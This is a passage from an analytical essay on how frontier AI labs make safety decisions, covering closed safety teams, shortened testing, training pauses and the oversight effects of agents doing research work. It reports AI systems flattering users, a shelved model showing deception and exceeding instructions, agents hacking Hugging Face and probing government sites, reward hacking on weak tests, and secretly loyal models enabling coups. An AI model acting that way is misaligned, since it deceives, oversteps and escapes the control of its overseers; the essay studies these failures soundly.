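OpenAI closed two more teams over the next 21 months. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world could cope with AGI, ended in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left to do independent research. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. The Mission Alignment team, six or seven people who explained the company's purpose to staff and the public, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI called it a support function whose work would continue elsewhere, and made its head, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam left the company in July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

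Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's exit agreement, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff working on the long-term dangers of AGI had left.

A company can close a safety team without doing less for safety. It may even do more, because safety employees who move to other teams can raise their concerns with engineers who would not otherwise hear them. But the company then has no manager who can request time or chips for the team's work, and outsiders no longer have a team budget or headcount to check. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing who took over each closed team's duties and how much time they spend on them each week.

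The three closures probably left fewer people at OpenAI whose job was to ask whether the company should go ahead. There is no public evidence that any of the three teams would have stopped a release, and Mission Alignment's role gave it little chance to do so. Competition doesn't explain the closures well, since a team of seven costs a company of OpenAI's size almost nothing.

### Less time for tests

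Reports about testing give more direct evidence about safety decisions. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of tests and adjustments. In May 2024 it launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that the team testing for catastrophic risks had about a week to do its work, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had cut no corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for the team.

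The Wall Street Journal later reported that a fuller analysis after the launch put GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness. In August the company published a final risk rating of "medium", which its rules allowed for release. So it seems that slower tests would not have stopped the release, though staff couldn't have known that in May. The launch date suggests that competition was a reason for the hurry, and the party invitations suggest that managers already treated the tests as a formality.

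The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some people testing o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of that model's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. That is surely true to some extent, but testers would have to work about 26 times as fast to fit GPT-4's six months of testing into five working days. They may not have needed to test o3 as much, because it built on an earlier model that OpenAI had already tested. The number of serious faults that users find after each release would be a better check than the number of days spent testing. If testing has become more efficient, users shouldn't find more faults as testing time falls.

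The best-documented organisational failure occurred in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published a frank account of what had happened. Its automated tests, none of which measured flattery, had looked good, and users in a trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

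OpenAI's managers gave more weight to numbers than to an expert's unease when they shipped the update. Managers did much the same before the Challenger launch, when Roger Boisjoly could offer no figures on cold O-rings. No rival forced OpenAI to ship the update that week. The company later changed its procedure so that such concerns can block a launch even if nobody can measure them, which amounts to admitting that the old procedure was at fault. The managers made a deliberate judgement rather than drifting into the decision, but a poor way of weighing evidence distorted it.

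In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine that used the unreleased GPT-4. It ran the test on users in India without the approval of a safety board that it shared with OpenAI. Kokotajlo described this to the New York Times in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. This was plainly an organisational failure, though the board might well have approved the test if asked.

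### David Robinson's case against trial and error

The most thorough criticism from inside a frontier developer is David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to judge dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wrote about how the company works, whereas most people who resign over safety, like Jacob Coxon a month earlier, write mainly about the danger of the technology.

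He argued that OpenAI owes its success to trial and error, which the company calls iterative deployment. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. He asked readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep, and lock hospitals out of their own computers.

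A hypothetical example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose each launch has a 10% chance of a serious failure. Over 12 launches, the chance of at least one is about 72%, which a company can tolerate if the failures are small. Now suppose that with each launch, the company learns enough to cut the chance of failure by a third, but the damage a failure could do doubles. By the twelfth launch, the chance of failure is only about 0.1%, but the expected damage (the chance of failure multiplied by the damage it would do) is about 24 times what it was at the first. The company would probably have an excellent recent record while running a bigger risk than ever.

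If the chance of failure fell by more than half each time, the expected damage would shrink and iterative deployment would be a good policy. Robinson's argument therefore depends on safeguards improving more slowly than the stakes rise. He thinks they do, because AI's abilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to make models act as people intend.

His alternative comes from nuclear power plants and busy airports, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). According to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026), he also wants a new science of keeping dangerous autonomous systems under control, and doesn't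 think that rules and new laws will be enough.

The longest account of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, is sensational in tone but includes two relevant details. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, running a reactor without a meltdown or helping a financial system grow without a crash. According to the article, staff were also so busy sprinting that they seldom had a chance to consider major changes. This is some of the most direct evidence for the charge of neglect, and it comes from someone who worked on safety at OpenAI. It isn't conclusive, because one person can't know the careers of several thousand colleagues, and hiring people with such experience isn't the same as studying organisations.

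Robinson also described a failure after OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down, and someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. If this is accurate, it is the strongest sign of an organisational fault in a dangerous setting. On an aircraft carrier, by contrast, even a junior sailor can suspend flight operations at once. At OpenAI, perhaps nobody was watching the alarm, or the person watching didn't know whether they were allowed to stop an expensive run, or someone with authority decided to wait. A log of who saw the alarm, and when, would settle which of these happened.

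Robinson's comparison with other industries has weaknesses. Aviation and nuclear power learned much from their own accidents, and the American nuclear industry overhauled its training and control rooms only after Three Mile Island. Engineers also understand how metal cracks and how a reactor core heats up, while nobody has an equally good theory of why a model misbehaves. That makes backup checks less reliable. Four checks that each catch nine faults in ten let through only one fault in 10,000 if they fail independently, but one in ten if they all miss the same faults. Robinson's call for a new science partly answers this objection, but it also means that AI companies can't simply copy power plants.

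An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." The company also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These statements answer the complaint about speed, and the company had held back a model that week. They don't address Robinson's point about expertise. They also don't answer his objection to trial and error, because most of the measures are improvements made after something had gone wrong.

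Some readers online said that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. That is a fair request, but the disclosure wouldn't explain why nobody answered the alarm for two and a half hours.

### The October dismissals

Two days before the essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. The two are best treated as separate events. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and that this broke the trust essential to its work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation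 that evaluates AI models.

All three had been posting about AI safety in the weeks before. One had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This is consistent with OpenAI's position that it dismissed them for how they handled information and not for their opinions, but also with OpenAI having lost patience with them. Achiam, who had left by then, didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but said that whether such a damaging step was justified depended greatly on the kind of information.

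Nobody has identified a safety decision that changed because OpenAI dismissed the three employees. The dismissals could still affect later decisions, because colleagues who can't see the evidence have to guess what the three did wrong, and cautious people will assume that a wide range of conduct is forbidden. An employee might stop talking to outside evaluators, even through approved channels. To tell whether OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary rule, an outsider would need to know how it had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety.

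### When companies did stop

In the two months before Robinson resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work for safety reasons at least five times.

| 2026 | Decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model and paused some testing | Its own tests showed large advances in hacking ability |
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold | The July incident and the risks of internal testing |
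| By 2 September | Anthropic temporarily paused some advanced training | Concern about agents that attack other systems |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training of its latest models again | Agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed its safety tests |

The last decision, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, is the best evidence against Robinson, because OpenAI found the problem before any customer had the model. It had been due in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI evidently had better tests for deception in 2026 than it had for flattery in 2025, when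 it lacked one.

Astra was also one of the easier models to give up. A model that often ignores instructions would annoy paying customers, so the sales team had its own reason not to want it. OpenAI also had a substitute, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it launched at its developer conference the next day at a fifth of Astra's price.

The pause in August probably cost more. It affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. This stage of training produces much of what a company will sell next. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that a new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, which OpenAI said it would not pass on to customers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quoted the company as saying that it had "incurred great cost".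 Experts told the magazine that the computing used to investigate the July incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI took in about $110 million a day in the third quarter, so even the higher figure is only a few hours' revenue. The delay to the largest runs must have cost far more, but no outsider can calculate how much.

These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of Raemon's argument, that by default companies can't stop. OpenAI told researchers to stop some of their most important work, and there were no reports of a staff revolt like the one in November 2023. But Raemon was asking about an indefinite halt, and OpenAI stopped for two weeks, while smaller training runs and product work continued. Staff who know a pause will end soon have little reason to fear for their jobs.

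OpenAI said it would resume training after the September pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Both training pauses followed incidents that embarrassed the company, as Robinson's account of trial and error would predict. Dan Shipper, who runs the software company Every, said researchers were worried because the problem seemed older and more widespread than they had first thought (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). If he is right, the companies did learn from the July incident, but they hadn't known what their own systems were doing.

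Anthropic's record is similar. In August the company said that it did not need to slow down. By early September it had become the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause in training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had also held back its Mythos-class model because of the risk of cyberattacks, and had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether they were necessary. The Opus 4 decision is more informative, because nothing had gone wrong and nobody outside the company was demanding the safeguards.

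When Anthropic became the second company to announce such a pause, Google DeepMind had not announced one. In August 2025, however, Google DeepMind did make a decision comparable to Anthropic's. Tests suggested that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model was approaching a threshold for helping people build weapons of mass destruction, so the company released the model with additional safeguards as a precaution.

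Before 2022, Google's engineers had built a capable chatbot, but executives refused to release it, partly because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google released its own chatbot, Bard, four months later. The New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop Bard's release because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google replied that it had limited the release and added safeguards because of such debates.

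### Drift, competition or a deliberate choice?

Bard is the clearest example of competition affecting a safety decision, because the company and the type of product stayed the same while a rival's launch changed what Google decided. But ChatGPT's launch also gave Google's leaders new information. Millions of people had used a chatbot that made things up and mostly tolerated it, so an executive could honestly have concluded that the risk was smaller than it had seemed.

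Competition also leaves companies some choice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a safety report. Two months later, Anthropic published a long safety report on the day it released Claude Opus 4. The companies were selling to many of the same customers, so if competition left them no choice, they should have behaved more alike.

A company may shorten a safety test because its standards gradually slipped, because of competition, or because it deliberately judged the risk acceptable, and each cause leaves different evidence. If standards slipped, investigators should find no record of anyone choosing a lower one, and leaders should be surprised by how far standards have fallen. If competition was the cause, tests should get shorter when a rival is about to launch and return to their earlier length afterwards, and other developers should do much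 the same. If the company made a deliberate judgement, there should be a document, written beforehand, that states the risk and names the person who accepted it, and the judgement should change when evidence about the risk changes. Anthropic produced such a document when it decided to drop its pledge to pause training, although it gave competition as one of its reasons.

| Case | Is an organisational cause shown? | Explanation that fits best so far | What would help settle it |
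|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment's computing power | Partly, from anonymous accounts | Drift, or a private change of priorities | Requests for chips and the replies |
| Closed safety teams | Not for any safety decision | Deliberate reorganisation | Who inherited the duties and budgets |
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Yes, the test bypassed the safety board | Unclear | Whether anyone decided to bypass it |
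| Bard, 2023 | Partly | Competition | Whether reviewers can stop a launch in quieter times |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Partly | Competition | Who set the date, and whether testers could move it |
| o3 tests, 2025 | No | Competition, or faster testing | Faults found after release |
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Yes, by OpenAI's own account | Deliberate judgement, badly informed | Largely settled |
| Unanswered alarm, 2026 | Probably | Drift, or unclear authority | The log of who saw it |
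| October 2026 dismissals | No safety decision identified | Disputed | Treatment of similar breaches unrelated to safety |
| Pauses and the cancelled model, 2026 | Yes, some checks worked | Deliberate judgement under public pressure | Whether pauses continue when attention fades |

Competition and the normalisation of deviance can also combine. A company might shorten its tests once to beat a rival, find that nothing bad happens, and plan the next launch around the shorter period. Competition would explain the first cut, and the normalisation of deviance would explain why the company never restored the lost time. Outsiders could see this if companies published the dates on which testing began and ended for every release. If testing time fell suddenly before a rival's launch and then recovered, that would point to competition alone, while a fall with no recovery would suggest that the shorter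 period had become normal. Testing might also take less time because it had become more efficient, so outsiders would also need to know how many faults were found later.

Evidence from the autumn of 2026 is hard to interpret because so many pressures favoured slowing down. Lawmakers were demanding a slowdown, Amodei had called for one and Altman had backed him, and Anthropic had already paused some of its training. OpenAI could therefore slow down with less risk of falling behind than usual. A better test would be whether OpenAI gave a junior tester two more weeks when a rival had just released a stronger model and nothing had gone wrong in public.

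## How will these companies change when AI does much of their work?

A junior tester at one of these companies may soon spend most of the day directing AI agents. Organisational researchers assume that people do an organisation's work, but this is becoming less true every month at frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how quickly this is changing.

### How much of the research AI already does

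OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had already built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In a second report, published in November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026)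 reports that agents completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a finished model.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices the company charges outside customers, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. October's rate would come to about $600,000 in a working year. The heaviest users used as much as $23,000 in a day. OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%.

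Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. It estimated this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely by itself. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how far AI had automated them. An outside check would be useful, since Claude was in effect grading its own contribution.

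METR, the evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Globaia's summary, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, mostly by helping researchers rather than replacing them.

### Will the companies get bigger or smaller?

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist, when an engineer could in principle sell each day's work to the highest bidder. He answered that using a market costs money, because buyers have to find someone suitable, agree a price and write a contract. A company avoids much of this by hiring the engineer and telling them what to do each morning. But managing people costs money too, and managers with too much to organise make mistakes. So a company should grow until doing one more task itself costs as much as paying someone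 outside to do it.

AI agents could make companies smaller or larger. They make it easier to find outside suppliers and check their work, which favours smaller companies. They also make it easier to organise work inside a company, which favours larger ones. Coase expected the telephone to make companies larger because it helped managers direct people at a distance. The second effect is probably the stronger one at frontier developers, because they own the agents and much of their work involves secrets they wouldn't share with a supplier.

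Coase measured a company's size by how much it does, not how many people it employs. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark suggest that a company of 100 people could one day do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By Coase's measure, that company would be enormous despite its small staff.

### Why checking becomes the slow part

In 1974 the organisational theorist Jay Galbraith described organisations as systems for processing information. Staff can handle routine work by following rules. When something unexpected happens, they ask a manager, who may ask a more senior one. More uncertain work raises more of these questions, until managers can't keep up. The organisation then has to allow more time, make teams more self-contained, build better systems for passing information upward, or let staff settle things directly with one another.

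Agents make the overload worse because they produce far more work, while managers have no more time to deal with it. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its main codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark admit that the eightfold increase overstates the gain in productivity, but they say human code review has already become a bottleneck.

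They explain this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 80% of a project ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would go only five times as fast.

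Suppose a project takes 50 days, ten of which go to safety checks that only people can do. If AI agents finish the other work almost immediately, the project takes about ten days, and nearly all of that time goes to the checks. The checks take as long as before, but they are now the only thing delaying the release. Managers who would not have objected to them when they took a fifth of the schedule may well push to shorten them.

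Management writers have long argued about how many people one person can supervise, which they call the span of control. In 1933 the consultant V. A. Graicunas counted every relationship a manager might have to think about, including those between subordinates and those with groups of them. For *n* subordinates he got:

*n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1)

The amount of attention the work needs is a better guide to how many people a manager can supervise than this formula, which gives 100 relationships for five subordinates and 222 for six. The formula is a poor guide because no manager thinks about every possible group, and many supervise far more than six people without trouble.

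OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much time researchers have to check their agents' work. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent half of an eight-hour day checking that work would have about five minutes for each hour the agents ran. That is enough time to see whether a program runs, but seldom enough to work out why a training run is behaving oddly. However, some of the agents' work needs no checking, and running time measures activity rather than results.

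Companies are therefore using AI to check AI, which is a version of Galbraith's better information system. Software at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to a person. If only 1% of the flagged records contained something serious, people would see at most 50 of the 1,000 serious cases each week. So what Anthropic's staff learn about their agents depends heavily on how well the software ranks the records.

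### A 50-person project becomes five people

Suppose 50 people build and test a new model. Forty are researchers and engineers, split into five teams. The other ten are the five team leaders, three safety testers, a security officer and the head of the project. Agents then take over most of the work. The head stays, along with one safety tester and three researchers who direct the agents.

| | 50 people | Five people directing agents |
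|---|---|---|
| People who see the raw test results | 12 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one of them raises a subtle fault | 72% | 19% |
| People who can object to the project head's decision | 49 | 4 |
| Refusals needed to stop the work | 10 of the 40 researchers and engineers | All three researchers |
| People who must approve a release | 8 | 2 |

The second row assumes that each person who sees the results has a 10% chance of spotting the fault and saying so. The fourth assumes that the larger project couldn't continue if it lost ten researchers, while any one of the three in the smaller project could direct all the agents. Three people can agree to refuse much more easily than ten, but the project head needs only one of the three to stay.

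Agents could more than make up for the missing human readers. If 20 agents read the results as well, and each has an independent 10% chance of flagging the fault, the chance that somebody hears about it rises to 90%. But if all 20 are copies of one model and miss the same things, the chance is only 27%, the same as with a single agent.

In a small project, the tester talks directly to the person in charge, so no middle manager can cut the warning from a summary, and structural secrecy should be less of a problem inside the project. The company could also require eight approvals for each release, however few people worked on it.

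What happens to the other 45 people matters as much. If the company keeps them, it might run ten projects of five people each. It would have as many people who might object as before, but each would know much less about the other projects. OpenAI shows early signs of this. Several teams there used to hold regular sessions for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 because agents now solve many of the problems, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Researchers get help sooner, but they lose an occasion to hear what colleagues are working on. An Anthropic employee described the same loss, saying that work there used to run on "a gift economy of small favors" and that, now that people ask Claude instead, "each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration".

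The people who remain may also understand their own project less well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to step in when the machine fails but deprives them of the practice they need to do it well. Another Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These remarks are more believable because Anthropic itself published them, but they don't show how many of its staff feel that way. The company's shift away from junior hiring could make the problem worse, because today's best reviewers learned by writing code.

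### Can scarce researchers restrain their leaders?

In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written in early 2025, a venture capitalist argues that employees are the best protection against reckless AI companies. One technologist had told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and that the best of them earned $5 million a year or more. A company that loses a few such people may not recover, so its leaders have to listen to them. He also thinks employees notice risks sooner than executives, have less pride at stake, and are less inclined to put raising the share price above everything else.

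He acknowledges that no single employee can probably stop a release, because executives control the money and the people who replace those who resign in protest often hold similar views to theirs.

The argument that employees have power over their leaders is convincing. The argument that they care little about the share price is now hard to believe, because NPR estimates that Anthropic's employees hold an average of $44 million each. Employees can also stop their leaders only when they disagree with them. In the clearest use of staff power so far, the November 2023 letter from OpenAI's employees defeated an attempt to restrain a chief executive.

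In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the power people have because they can refuse to help may not last. They write mainly about how a small group could take over a country. In the past, anyone who tried this needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI could do the work of these people, and leaders could make the AI loyal to them alone. *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns that someone could secretly build such loyalty into a model that other people then rely on.

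Their argument depends on AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and cyberattacks. But it could also apply to much more ordinary decisions inside a company. For example, an executive who wants to release a model before the testers have finished needs only enough cooperation to do so.

If a company has 300 qualified researchers and nine in ten would refuse to work on a project its leaders want, 30 are still willing. That is too few for a project that needs 50 people, but more than enough for one that needs five. The smaller project is also easier to keep secret. If each person has a 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one of them does is about 64% with 50 people and 10% with five.

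#### AI systems can refuse too

Dario Amodei told Patel that Claude should normally do what people ask but is unwilling to do something dangerous or harm someone. If a model reliably refused a certain kind of request, every copy would refuse it. That might be a better safeguard than relying on employees, who may comply because they fear losing their income.

But refusal would work best for flagrant requests. An instruction to cut a week from a test doesn't look harmful, and an agent may not know enough about the company to see why it matters. Anthropic also writes the principles that Claude learns. Patel objected that the company's staff can change them at any time, and Amodei replied that companies should publish their principles so that outsiders can compare and criticise them. A company also can't simply make its models more willing to refuse, because people might then struggle to correct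 a model that was wrong. Amodei said Anthropic had deliberately kept Claude closer to following instructions.

#### Agents leave better records

AI agents can leave a record of everything they do, whereas people settle a lot in corridors and on the phone. With such records, investigators could see after an accident who had known what, which took Vaughan years to piece together at NASA. Leaders would also find it harder to claim they never received a warning.

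Records help only if someone independent can read them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers. That may be true, and METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic decided what everyone else could see. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access like that of its own risk teams.

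#### Skilled people may stay scarce

Agents still need people to tell them what is worth doing. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people. But they said Codex had helped produce important insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of the agents in coming up with ideas.

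Anthropic tested this kind of judgement. Its staff found 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The company's best model beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

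Even if talent stays scarce, that scarcity will probably protect fewer employees. A researcher who directs 100 agents is harder to replace than one who directs none, and so has more power over the company's leaders, while colleagues whose work the agents took over have less. Employees' check on the leaders then depends on what a few very well-paid people believe.

### Do findings about people apply to agents?

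Some leaders of frontier AI companies clearly don't understand how their own organisations will change. An AI agent has no career or shares, so it has nothing to gain from keeping quiet about a fault, and Morrison and Milliken's explanation of why employees stay silent doesn't apply to it. But agents can still learn to tell their supervisors what they want to hear, just as ChatGPT learned to flatter people.

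Kerr's argument about rewarding one thing while hoping for another applies almost literally to AI models trained by reinforcement learning. If training rewards a model for code that passes poor tests, the model may learn to pass them without solving the problem. A human engineer might avoid doing this out of conscience or professional pride, but a company can't assume that its AI agents will.

Companies grow very differently when their workers are AIs. Patel pointed out that they can "hire copies of a vetted AI model", whereas a company takes a new risk with each human recruit. This would prevent growth from diluting a company's culture, at least among agents. But suppose a vetting process has a 1% chance of passing a candidate with a serious hidden fault. A company that hires 1,000 people will end up with about ten bad recruits, and their colleagues may notice them. If it runs 1,000 copies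 of one model instead, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that all of them do.

The company also replaces that workforce whenever it switches to a new model. The new agents have no record of the last time somebody tried to stop a training run unless a person has written it down. That may be good for the company if it leads people to put its rules in writing. But a decision to switch models, perhaps made by a small team, can also change overnight how most of the company's work gets done.

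Research on accidents may carry over best, because much of it concerns how parts of a system interact rather than what people feel. Independent checks lose most of their value when they share a weakness, whether people or AI systems carry them out. Anthropic estimated that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This is encouraging, because people wrote that code and missed those bugs. But Claude now writes most of the code, and its reviews may be less useful when the author is another copy of the same model.

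Agents might also make a pause easier, since they don't get demoralised or take their knowledge to a rival when someone stops their work. But the chips don't stay idle. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power going to experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. Staff moved much of it to other models that same week, which made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI's September report presents this shift as natural, because computing power remains valuable and people will find other uses for it. Raemon had worried in 2023 that researchers with nothing to do during a pause would go on making models more capable.

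### What leaders say about their own staff

Amodei has been the most specific. He told Patel that having AI write 90% of the code is very different from needing 90% fewer software engineers, because engineers can move to higher-level work. He expects that reduction to happen as well. He was talking about the profession as a whole and gave no number for Anthropic, which has been hiring quickly.

Favaro and Clark expect people at Anthropic to stop writing code once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to spend their time reviewing it. If AI systems learn to build their own successors, most human effort would probably go into overseeing and verifying what the systems do. The essay doesn't cover how many people that would take, or whether those people could stop the work if their managers disagreed.

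OpenAI's September report states that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", but it doesn't identify them or commit the company to keeping a minimum number of them. The change also extends well beyond research: according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the average lawyer or recruiter there now does most of their work with AI through Codex. Their colleagues rely on them to notice legal problems or unsuitable candidates. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company published the September figures over the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. So its leaders are worried about what faster research could lead to, but they have said much less about what it will do to the company.

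In 2025 Demis Hassabis expected AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job within a few years. Comparable figures for Google DeepMind's own research, or a plan for its staff, are harder to find.

OpenAI and Anthropic have counted agents' working hours, lines of code and dollars per researcher, but neither has published a count of how many people can still object to a training run. That omission is better evidence of neglect than anything in the leaders' speeches, though the companies may have discussed the matter privately, since few companies announce in advance which jobs they expect to lose. Favaro and Clark suggest that spotting and fixing bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation can have. Their example of a bottleneck is human review, but they don't discuss which bottlenecks a careful company should keep.

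## Would organisational research help, and which remedies have evidence?

Organisational researchers ought to be able to advise a careful company on which bottlenecks to keep. But they may be much better at explaining failures than at predicting them. If so, AI leaders lose little by ignoring their work.

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave participants an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants who were told a particular outcome thought it had been more likely all along than participants who weren't told. Investigators of a space shuttle accident have the same problem, because they already know how the flight ended.

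Organisational researchers have made few forecasts precise enough to score. Charles Perrow made one in 1984, when he predicted in *Normal Accidents* that, without a lot of luck, a nuclear accident would breach a reactor's containment within ten years. Chernobyl exploded two years later, but it had no containment building like those at the American plants he mainly wrote about. None of those plants had such an accident, so his forecast was at best half right.

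A theory of drift predicts which way standards will move, but seldom predicts when that will cause an accident. Leaders can manage without knowing when, but they need to know whether a particular change, such as having the safety team report to someone else, would make an accident less likely. Researchers can sometimes test this by experiment.

### A trial in Indian textile plants

The best-known experiment on management is reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert and colleagues. They approached 66 textile firms near Mumbai, and 17 agreed to take part. They randomly chose 11 of these, with 14 plants in the trial, to receive five months of free help from consultants. The other six firms, with one plant each, got one month of diagnosis and no help making changes. The consultants recommended 38 practices, such as recording every defect, meeting daily to discuss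 problems and servicing looms before they broke.

The plants that received the full help went from using about a quarter of the practices to more than 60%, and their productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Many owners had never heard of the practices or had assumed they wouldn't pay. The owners were experienced and had every reason to want higher profits, so the trial is good evidence that capable leaders can neglect useful knowledge about organisations for years.

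When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control group. Plants often dropped practices because managers had left or directors had no time. A company where half the staff arrived this year could lose good practices much faster.

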